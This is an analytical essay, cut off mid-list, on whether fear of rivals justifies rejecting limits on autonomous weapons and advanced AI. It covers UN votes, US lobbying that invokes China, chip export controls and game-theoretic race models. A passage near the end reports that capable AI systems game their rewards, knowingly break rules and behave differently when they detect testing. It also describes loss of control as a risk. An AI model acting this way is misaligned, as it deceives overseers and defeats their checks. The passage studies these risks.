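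### The opponents' reasons

Russia voted against the first UN resolution on these weapons in November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the Russian delegate said that international law already applies in full and needs no adapting. He added that autonomous weapons can outperform a human operator, make errors less likely, and play an important part in defence and in fighting terrorists. He also said the CCW's expert group was the only suitable forum because it included the main states doing the research and respected their legitimate defence interests.

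The American delegation argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires and encourage responsible conduct, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. It also pointed to the weapons' precision. Israel also holds that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to Dias's *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028* (2026).

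Most of the opponents' case is separate from the competitor argument, because the adequacy of existing law doesn't depend on whether a rival has autonomous weapons. Nobody disputes that the law applies to these weapons. It requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, and the ICRC worries that a commander cannot reliably do so with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict. If a treaty would only repeat rules the opponents already follow, signing it would barely restrict them, so their resistance suggests that they expect it to forbid something they want to do. They could reply that a vague new rule might also prohibit weapons that are now lawful.

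The claim about accuracy doesn't depend on rivals either. It may be true of some weapons, since machines don't get tired or frightened, and greater accuracy could spare civilians. But this is a reason to permit accurate weapons, not the unpredictable ones that the ICRC wants to forbid. It is a stronger argument against the proposed ban on weapons that target people, because a machine might one day make fewer mistakes than a soldier. However, the ICRC also objects to those weapons on moral grounds, which greater accuracy would not address.

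Russia's claim that the weapons are useful for defence is about military value. Its point about the forum is closer to the competitor argument, because rules made without the states that do the research would leave those states free to continue. That is a reason to want rivals inside a treaty, but Russia opposes any binding treaty, including one that would bind its rivals.

In the related debate on military AI in general, the United States has come closer to talking about competition. In November 2025 it voted against a resolution on the subject, having supported a similar one the year before. Its delegation objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links this to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. That aim goes further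 than the competitor argument, which is only that a country should not be the one left without the technology. A government that wants to win such a race might refuse a mutual ban even if it were sure that its rivals would comply.

The competitor argument probably matters most for speed. Armies want AI partly to find and hit targets faster. An army whose drones wait for a person to approve each shot may lose to one whose drones don't, so how much an army gains by leaving the person out depends on what its enemy does. This might help explain why the American and Russian delegates removed the requirement for a human check, though neither government used the argument in the statements described above.

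If a country worries that human control would make its weapons slower than a rival's, a rule that binds both is a better answer than a unilateral one. The United States said during the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. Under a mutual rule, each country would still have to believe that the other's drones were waiting for human approval.

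Opponents of a ban also have a selfish reason to want limits. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get. A similar fear helped persuade officers to give up blinding lasers, but it seems to have had less influence here, perhaps because large armies expect to gain much more from autonomous weapons than they did from lasers.

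### The votes in the General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly a majority decides, and there the opponents have lost every year since 2023.

| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to future negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 |
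| October 2026 (committee vote) | Negotiations on rules | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The figures for the first three years come from Human Rights Watch (2024), the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly.

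Support held steady as the requests became more demanding, which suggests that most governments want some kind of rule. The five states that voted against the 2026 text were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The week before the Geneva conference, North Korea boasted of a new torpedo system that uses AI.

The vote totals still exaggerate support for a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this sort are recommendations, so a government can vote for one without giving anything up. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Japan neither opposed the December 2025 resolution nor abstained on it, but a year later they wanted only a non-binding document.

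### How a few states set the result

A CCW decision in Geneva needs the agreement of every party, so a single objection is enough to block it, whereas the five votes against in New York could not outweigh the 163 in favour. Supporters of a treaty knew this, so they had to choose between a text Russia would accept and no text at all.

The rule also spared other reluctant governments from having to object openly. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose and negotiated in bad faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. But they would accept only non-binding wording. Once Russia had blocked a binding mandate, Britain, Germany and the others did not need to, and nobody can be sure which of them would have. If Russia had dropped its objections on the last night, the conference might still have ended with much the same result.

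Human Rights Watch (2026) and its fellow campaigners accuse some states of "weaponizing" consensus. But governments with large armies take part because the consensus rule means nobody can outvote them, and a treaty they accepted would cover the countries most likely to use the weapons. Russia gave a similar reason in 2023 for keeping the talks in the CCW, and the United States also opposed starting a parallel process elsewhere. This argument is weaker after 12 years of talks that have produced no rules. The same veto will apply in 2028, when the experts have to recommend a legal form by consensus.

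### What a treaty outside the CCW would gain and lose

Supporters could try again inside the convention. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) suggested that a group of states might use Article 8, which lets them send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must then notify all the parties. That would force governments to respond, but it would not make Russia or the United States sign the protocol.

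The alternatives are to negotiate through the General Assembly or to hold a separate conference of willing states, as the countries that banned landmines and cluster munitions did. Either would remove the veto and probably produce a stronger treaty sooner. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American proposal for five years of talks and said governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. A new treaty could also cover police use of such weapons, which falls outside the CCW (Fortune, 2021).

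Most of the countries that make autonomous weapons would probably not join a ban. Diplomats warned after the 2021 conference that a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries that joined it produced no such weapons, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Crootof's test of a successful ban also requires countries that produce the weapons to join. Many of the governments that joined the landmine treaty, by contrast, had mines to destroy.

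Such a treaty could still have some effect on countries that stayed out. The United States has made little use of landmines or cluster munitions for years, though it joined neither treaty, perhaps partly because of public disapproval. But cluster munitions leave bomblets behind as evidence, and it would be much harder to show that no person had approved a drone strike. Countries near Russia would also face the difficulty that led five of them to leave the landmine treaty, which is that they would have accepted a limit that Russia had not.

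### Are the weapons already in use?

The evidence that weapons have attacked autonomously is thinner than headlines suggest, mainly because people outside an army can't easily tell whether a person approved a particular strike. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that the first attack by an autonomous drone might have taken place in Libya. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that by 2025 both sides in Ukraine had used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. But the pilot of a drone that uses AI to follow a tank may still decide whether to fire.

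*Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) reports that at a press conference in August 2026, neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm that anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon against people. In early September, an AFP report published in The Express Tribune as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) stated that countries were already using weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. These accounts can both be true, since a person may have been in charge of a weapon that is able to attack by itself.

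By November activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in some cases, although the Associated Press said there had been no widespread rollout. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Some reports of this kind confuse autonomous weapons with AI that helps people choose targets. According to Antena 3, Israel and the United States have used AI to help choose targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If a person then approves each strike, the weapon is not autonomous, however quickly that person has to decide.

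In Ukraine, operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect people to still decide whether to strike, according to РБК-Україна.

#### Has use changed any government's position?

The main opponents of a treaty, Russia, the United States and Israel, were already resisting one in 2018, before there was good evidence that anyone had used autonomous weapons. Deployment therefore can't explain their initial opposition, although it may make them harder to persuade from now on. A better explanation is that they expected the weapons to be valuable, which fits Crootof's 2015 prediction that states would not accept a complete ban.

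Support for binding rules has grown from 26 states in 2018 to 68 in 2021 and about 100 in 2026. Reports that autonomous weapons have been used may have contributed, since campaigners and diplomats constantly cite these reports. But most of the new supporters are not leading producers and have less to give up.

Some governments have moved the other way. The United States voted for the committee's resolution in 2023 and against the Assembly's in 2025, after Trump returned to office. It had opposed a binding treaty under earlier presidents too, so the change was mostly in how openly it objected. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. In 2021 a new German coalition promised to work for a binding international ban, but by 2026 a different government wanted a non-binding agreement. Poland abstained in December 2025, a few months after it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty.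 The war in Ukraine may well have influenced Germany and Poland, though one cannot infer a government's reasons from its vote.

India voted against the committee's resolution in 2023 but was no longer among the states opposing or abstaining in December 2025.

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a country at war will always refuse limits. It depends heavily on drones, is making them more autonomous and faces an enemy that rejects any treaty, yet it was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one. It might lose little under a rule that kept a person in charge of each strike, if its forces mostly work that way already. Its support also does not prove that it would obey a new protocol during the war, since it belongs to the landmine treaty and has kept using mines.

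## How has the argument been used against limits on advanced AI?

Few of the limits proposed for advanced AI in the United States would amount to a ban. Most would make companies test their systems, respect copyright in their training data, or wait some weeks before a release. Opponents have used the competitor argument, citing China, even against these milder rules.

### The case as its holders make it

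The case usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would be decisive in the contest between states and that the Chinese Communist Party would realise this. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power stations to stay ahead. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, wrote in an essay opposing safety regulation that the greatest single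 risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would win global dominance.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, identifies three beliefs that made this argument persuasive in Washington: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain a lasting advantage. If all three are true, a delay of a few months could matter for decades, but it would matter much less if the second country would catch up within a year.

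Some people with no commercial stake in AI also hold this view. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, argues that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post". As evidence of AI's military value, he cites tests in which 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system matched the speed and efficiency of a cell of 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq. He adds that in February 2026 the same system helped planners choose more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. These figures show that today's AI is useful in war, but they are weaker evidence that the first country to build a better system keeps its advantage. Späth also reports that openly available models have repeatedly caught up with the leading ones within months.

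Strauss feared in 1949 that the Soviet Union might be ahead. Most Americans who make the national defence argument about AI think their country is ahead and fear losing its lead. The strength of their argument therefore depends on how long the lead is and how much a rule would shorten it. A three-month safety test would only shorten a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead behind.

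### Who promoted the idea of a race

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced who had promoted the idea of an AI race with China since 2017, and what they wanted. Liu's article in Transformer presents much of the evidence, which comes from advertisements, testimony to Congress, company submissions, campaign spending and interviews with specialists on China. Worry about such a race began in 2017, when China's government announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

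| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would let it pull ahead | Lighter rules after a privacy scandal |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Its plans and progress should worry all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
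| 2024 | A website funded by Andreessen's firm | A Californian safety bill would let it take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | It could surge ahead | No patchwork of state laws |

An American official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Zuckerberg had also prepared to say in his 2018 testimony that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes the same argument being used to oppose competition and privacy rules and to support public funding for AI.

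*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found a common belief that American AI companies were doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. One speaker also used China as a warning about regulation, cautioning senators against "the Chinese model approach", meaning state-directed regulation.

The study's most useful finding is that people used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Liu describes two networks. The first was most influential under President Biden and included Schmidt, the research organisations CSET and RAND, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips. The second has been more influential under President Trump and includes Andreessen's firm, Nvidia and David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's AI adviser until March 2026.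 It wants fewer rules in the US and more sales abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Liu accepts that some of these people believe what they say. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others act on his forecast, but he may also have invested because he believed it. Liu's own publication also has an interest to declare, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which are among the organisations she criticises.

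The evidence establishes who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but not whether the argument is true.

### Copyright, state laws and superintelligence

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one supporting each proposal. The company cited rivalry with China as a reason for more data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. It also wanted relief from state AI laws, and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return.

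The copyright argument was that Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked, so American developers would lose if they had to ask permission. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that authors should bear the cost. A government that thought the training vital to defence could pay for licences with public money, much as it pays for the aluminium in a fighter aircraft.

The argument about state laws has a similar gap. Complying with fifty different sets of rules takes time and lawyers, which is a good reason to have one national rule, but that rule could still be strict.

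The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened with the statement that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It sought to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state rules. OpenAI had asked for much of this in its submission, but the administration had been moving toward these policies since January, so the overlap is weak evidence that the submission persuaded anyone.

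The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went much further than any state law. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues report the objection that each country would be tempted to carry on anyway. The strength of that objection depends on how much the parties doubt that they can check each other's compliance.

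Some opponents have treated talking to China as suspect in itself. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation set the global standard. Neither addressed whether the American and Chinese governments could reach an agreement. Talk of a race may also make an agreement harder to reach. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's plan made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

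### The executive order of May 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared hackers would use it against power grids and banks. In response, officials drafted an executive order under which companies could give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that the agencies could find and fix weaknesses first. Participation was voluntary, and the draft ruled out any reading that would create compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, considered the order about as mild as a serious response could be.

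Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

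Sacks had called Trump that morning. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies building advanced AI, made similar calls. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become in effect a licence and slow new models, and that a later president could make it compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had both indicated that they supported the order.

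The competitor argument was not a strong objection to this draft. A company that thought waiting would make it lose the race could decline to take part, and one that took part could work on its next model during the wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a 90-day wait is still a real burden, and they cite the critic Neil Chilson, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If the government could test six models at once, each would come out up to 90 days later, but the delay would not grow. If it could test only one at a time, six models would need 540 days, and the queue would lengthen every quarter. Much of the burden therefore depended on how many testers the government hired.

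The postponement may have had other causes. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a source who said Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the main differences were that the government would get access for up to 30 days instead of 90, and that officials would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes the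 order as a major change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

The opponents briefly delayed the order and shortened the wait before companies could sell a product, but they could not stop the order. They may not have needed the argument about China to shorten the wait, since companies dislike such waits whoever their rivals are.

### Selling chips to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced of these chips, along with the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. Trump's Commerce Department blocked H20 sales to China too in 2025, but the president reversed the decision after personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

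Both sides of the dispute cited the rivalry with China. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted" to American technology. On the other side, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the sales endangered the country's "economic and military edge" in AI.

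Huang's case is a more sophisticated form of "if we do not sell it, others will". He added that a Chinese supplier would grow stronger from the orders that Nvidia turned down. But the argument depends on China being able to get equally good chips elsewhere. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that money was never his problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He would have had little reason to complain if DeepSeek could have bought equivalent chips in China.

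*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that U.S. chip controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, while Chinese developers adapted by making their models need less computing. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success shows the controls failed, because its engineers either did without the best chips or got them illegally. That conclusion doesn't follow, because we can't tell from a good Chinese model how much better it would have been with more chips, or how much sooner it would have appeared.

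Lutnick's remark about addiction then angered officials in Beijing, where people remember the opium trade, and the officials told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips, according to Phenomenal World. China's refusal to buy the chips supports Huang's claim that the country would build its own industry, but undermines his hope that sales could prevent this. The Trump administration has since also allowed conditional sales of a more powerful chip, the H200.

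The two sides disagree about what winning means. Selling a rival the means to build AGI makes little sense if AGI is close and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. But Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Selling chips abroad may be sensible if AI is a product that spreads gradually, like electricity.

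But doubting that AGI is near also weakens the case against safety rules at home, because someone who doubts it cannot easily claim that 90 days of testing would make America lose a decisive advantage. Sacks could correctly reply that speed also wins customers. He would then be defending market share, which a government can weigh against safety as it does for cars and medicines.

Companies seem to have adjusted their arguments to what the government would accept. In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI plan, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American chips. By September, after the administration had reversed its position on the H20 chip, executives were talking openly about spreading American technology abroad, though Lisa Su of AMD, Nvidia's competitor, still accepted controls on the very best chips. The government's position had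 changed in those six months, although China was no less of a rival.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026 some people building advanced AI began to ask for limits on themselves. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a call, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators without waiting for others. Leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

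Amodei had done much to promote the idea of a race. In 2024 he wanted a group of democracies to build AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips to keep up, and he has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it got powerful AI first. Holding rivals back is compatible with slowing down, since a country that has done so can slow down at less risk. AI companies also face a version of the competitor argument at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the view that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, they could remove much of the pressure on one another by slowing down together.

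Companies' positions on a slowdown may reflect self-interest, since a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. The American proposal of 1970 on multiple warheads would have suited the United States in the same way. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. Zuckerberg, whose company had been trying to catch up, had written in August that the country needed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

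Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's reply to the calls: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay there. This is an argument against one country slowing down alone, but Amodei had also asked for international cooperation. Trump's defenders could fairly answer that no agreement with China existed, and that Amodei's other two steps would restrain American companies in the meantime.

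The government did accept some measures. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require the companies to slow development.

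### Did the argument change any decisions?

Politicians may cite competition with China because it persuaded them or because it sounds better than their other reasons. One way to tell is to check whether the decision came before the evidence cited for it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Sacks later said that DeepSeek's new model, R1, proved Trump right, because the order had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, so the argument about R1 can only have justified a decision that Trump had already made.

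California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, is also poor evidence that the argument works. It would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The state legislature passed it despite the campaign about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for the risks of how people used them. Lobbying may have influenced him even though he didn't mention it in his veto message, but companies had also told him that the bill would drive business out of the state.

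The 2022 chip controls are the best example of the rivalry with China changing policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general came to focus on China and what it might do if it reached AGI first. The controls reduced American chip companies' sales, so the companies' profits do not explain them. However, the controls limited a competitor, so they are weak evidence about whether the same fear would stop officials from adopting domestic limits they otherwise wanted.

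The order of May 2026 comes closest to a direct test, because Sacks made the argument in the morning and Trump repeated it to reporters the same day. The argument probably caused the postponement, or at least gave Trump a reason he liked. But it did not outweigh concern about Mythos for long. Bessent and others in the administration took the danger seriously and wanted the order signed, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to go further and make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters published the day after the postponement, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll and campaigns for such rules, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, as with poison gas in 1926, the argument seems to have persuaded a few decision-makers more than it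 persuaded the public.

In January 2025 Sacks treated DeepSeek's success, which suggested that America's lead over China was narrow, as a reason to remove rules. In May 2026 Trump gave America's lead over everybody as a reason not to add any. If fear of China were deciding policy, Washington should be more willing to accept a delay when its lead is comfortable than when it is narrow. Since both a narrow lead and a secure one have been used against regulation, the size of the lead cannot be deciding policy. The China argument has had more visible influence on details, such as whether the government gets 30 or 90 days with a new model.

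## Does the argument hold for superintelligent AI?

A Soviet hydrogen bomb threatened Washington far more than it threatened Moscow. With superintelligence, a state would have reason to fear its own system as well as its rival's, because people might lose the ability to correct or stop it.

Physicists briefly faced a similar problem during the Second World War, when some feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to chance the end of mankind. Calculations before the first test put the probability very low, so nobody had to make that choice, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

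Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to take the danger seriously. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently. A superintelligence could do harm without being hostile, since power and resources would help it pursue almost any goal. Others are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses once were.

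### What happens to the premises

The risk of losing control of the AI weakens the competitor argument's premise that the rival will go ahead, because a rival that believes in the danger has its own reason to stop. It also weakens the premise that being the only side without the technology is worse than both sides having it, because if the rival's system escapes control, a system we built in a hurry may not protect us.

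But the argument can hold even when the risk is large. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it built one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. A Chinese superintelligence would leave Americans at the mercy of either China or an uncontrolled machine. If the United States considers all these disasters equally bad, it will build. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse that decision.

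They mainly argue that the conditions that would make winning the race decisive would also make superintelligence harder to control. Advocates of racing expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or could see defeat coming and interfere. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave engineers little time to develop and test ways to control the system. Someone who expects gradual progress has less reason to worry about either losing control or coming second.

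Katzke and Futerman add that an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect, because a machine that could overpower other countries would also give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens.

Defenders of racing can reply that it matters who builds superintelligence first. If a careful country would have a 15 percent chance of losing control of it and a careless one 40 percent, everyone is safer if the careful country wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. This is a good argument if the leader really is more careful, can keep its lead, and is willing to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that willingness, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

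The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even if AI developers matched the security at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Developers who had put off safety work until the end would then have little time for it.

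### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the earliest of the formal models here. It covers how carefully competitors build AI, but competitors can't choose to stop. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

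A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility towards that rival. A fully hostile team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where ability ranges from 0 to 2, so dropping every precaution can make up for half the largest possible gap in ability.

| What teams know | Two teams, full hostility | Two teams, half hostility | Five teams, full hostility |
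|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% risk of disaster | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer, and in this example adding teams makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals' progress can also increase the danger. When the leading team knows that another is close behind, it cuts corners to stay ahead. A mutual ban needs inspectors to show that both countries are complying, but inspectors could therefore make a race more dangerous if they reveal how close the two countries are.

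### Which game is it?

Katzke and Futerman argue that states can hold back, because an informed government would prefer that nobody raced and would race only if it expected others to. This makes the choice a trust game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs assume that the second number in each cell of their table belongs to the player choosing the row.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even poor verification would be enough.

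That result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back while its rival builds. If a rival's superintelligence would bring total military dominance, being left behind might be far worse than joining a race that either side could win. If the payoff is −10 instead, the game is still a trust game, but for holding back to be the better choice, a state must be about 58 percent sure that its rival will do the same, up from 11 percent.

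Whether the race is a trust game depends on how the danger compares with the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both bear a cost *c* if either hurried. If only one country hurries, the other still has a probability *x*, below one-half, of coming first.

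A country that hurries against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a trust game. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.2, for example, the dividing line is at *c* = 2.4. But however large *c* is, a country still does better to hurry if the other hurries, because both bear all of *c* anyway.

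Abraham and colleagues then model the race over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in each round. Until it arrives, both countries earn something from lesser AI. If they fix their pace at the start, both can stay careful only if [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] is less than the careful country's earnings per round minus what it would earn by hurrying alone.

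Suppose *c* is 5, which is high enough to make the single-round version a trust game, but hurrying earns an extra 0.5 each round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about −0.29 and the right side is −0.5, so restraint fails. If the chance is 50 percent, the left side is −2.6 and restraint can hold. The extra earnings come every round but the catastrophe comes only once, so profit can keep countries racing while AGI looks distant, even if they would slow down if it looked close.

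Fear of later punishment deters cheating in many repeated games, but it works less well for AGI because whoever develops it ends the game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds dangers that accumulate over time and likewise finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

### When catastrophe costs more than winning is worth

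Roussel and colleagues build on this work in a preprint of May 2026 that has not been through peer review. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They ask when a state would choose to pause development out of self-interest. Their answer depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
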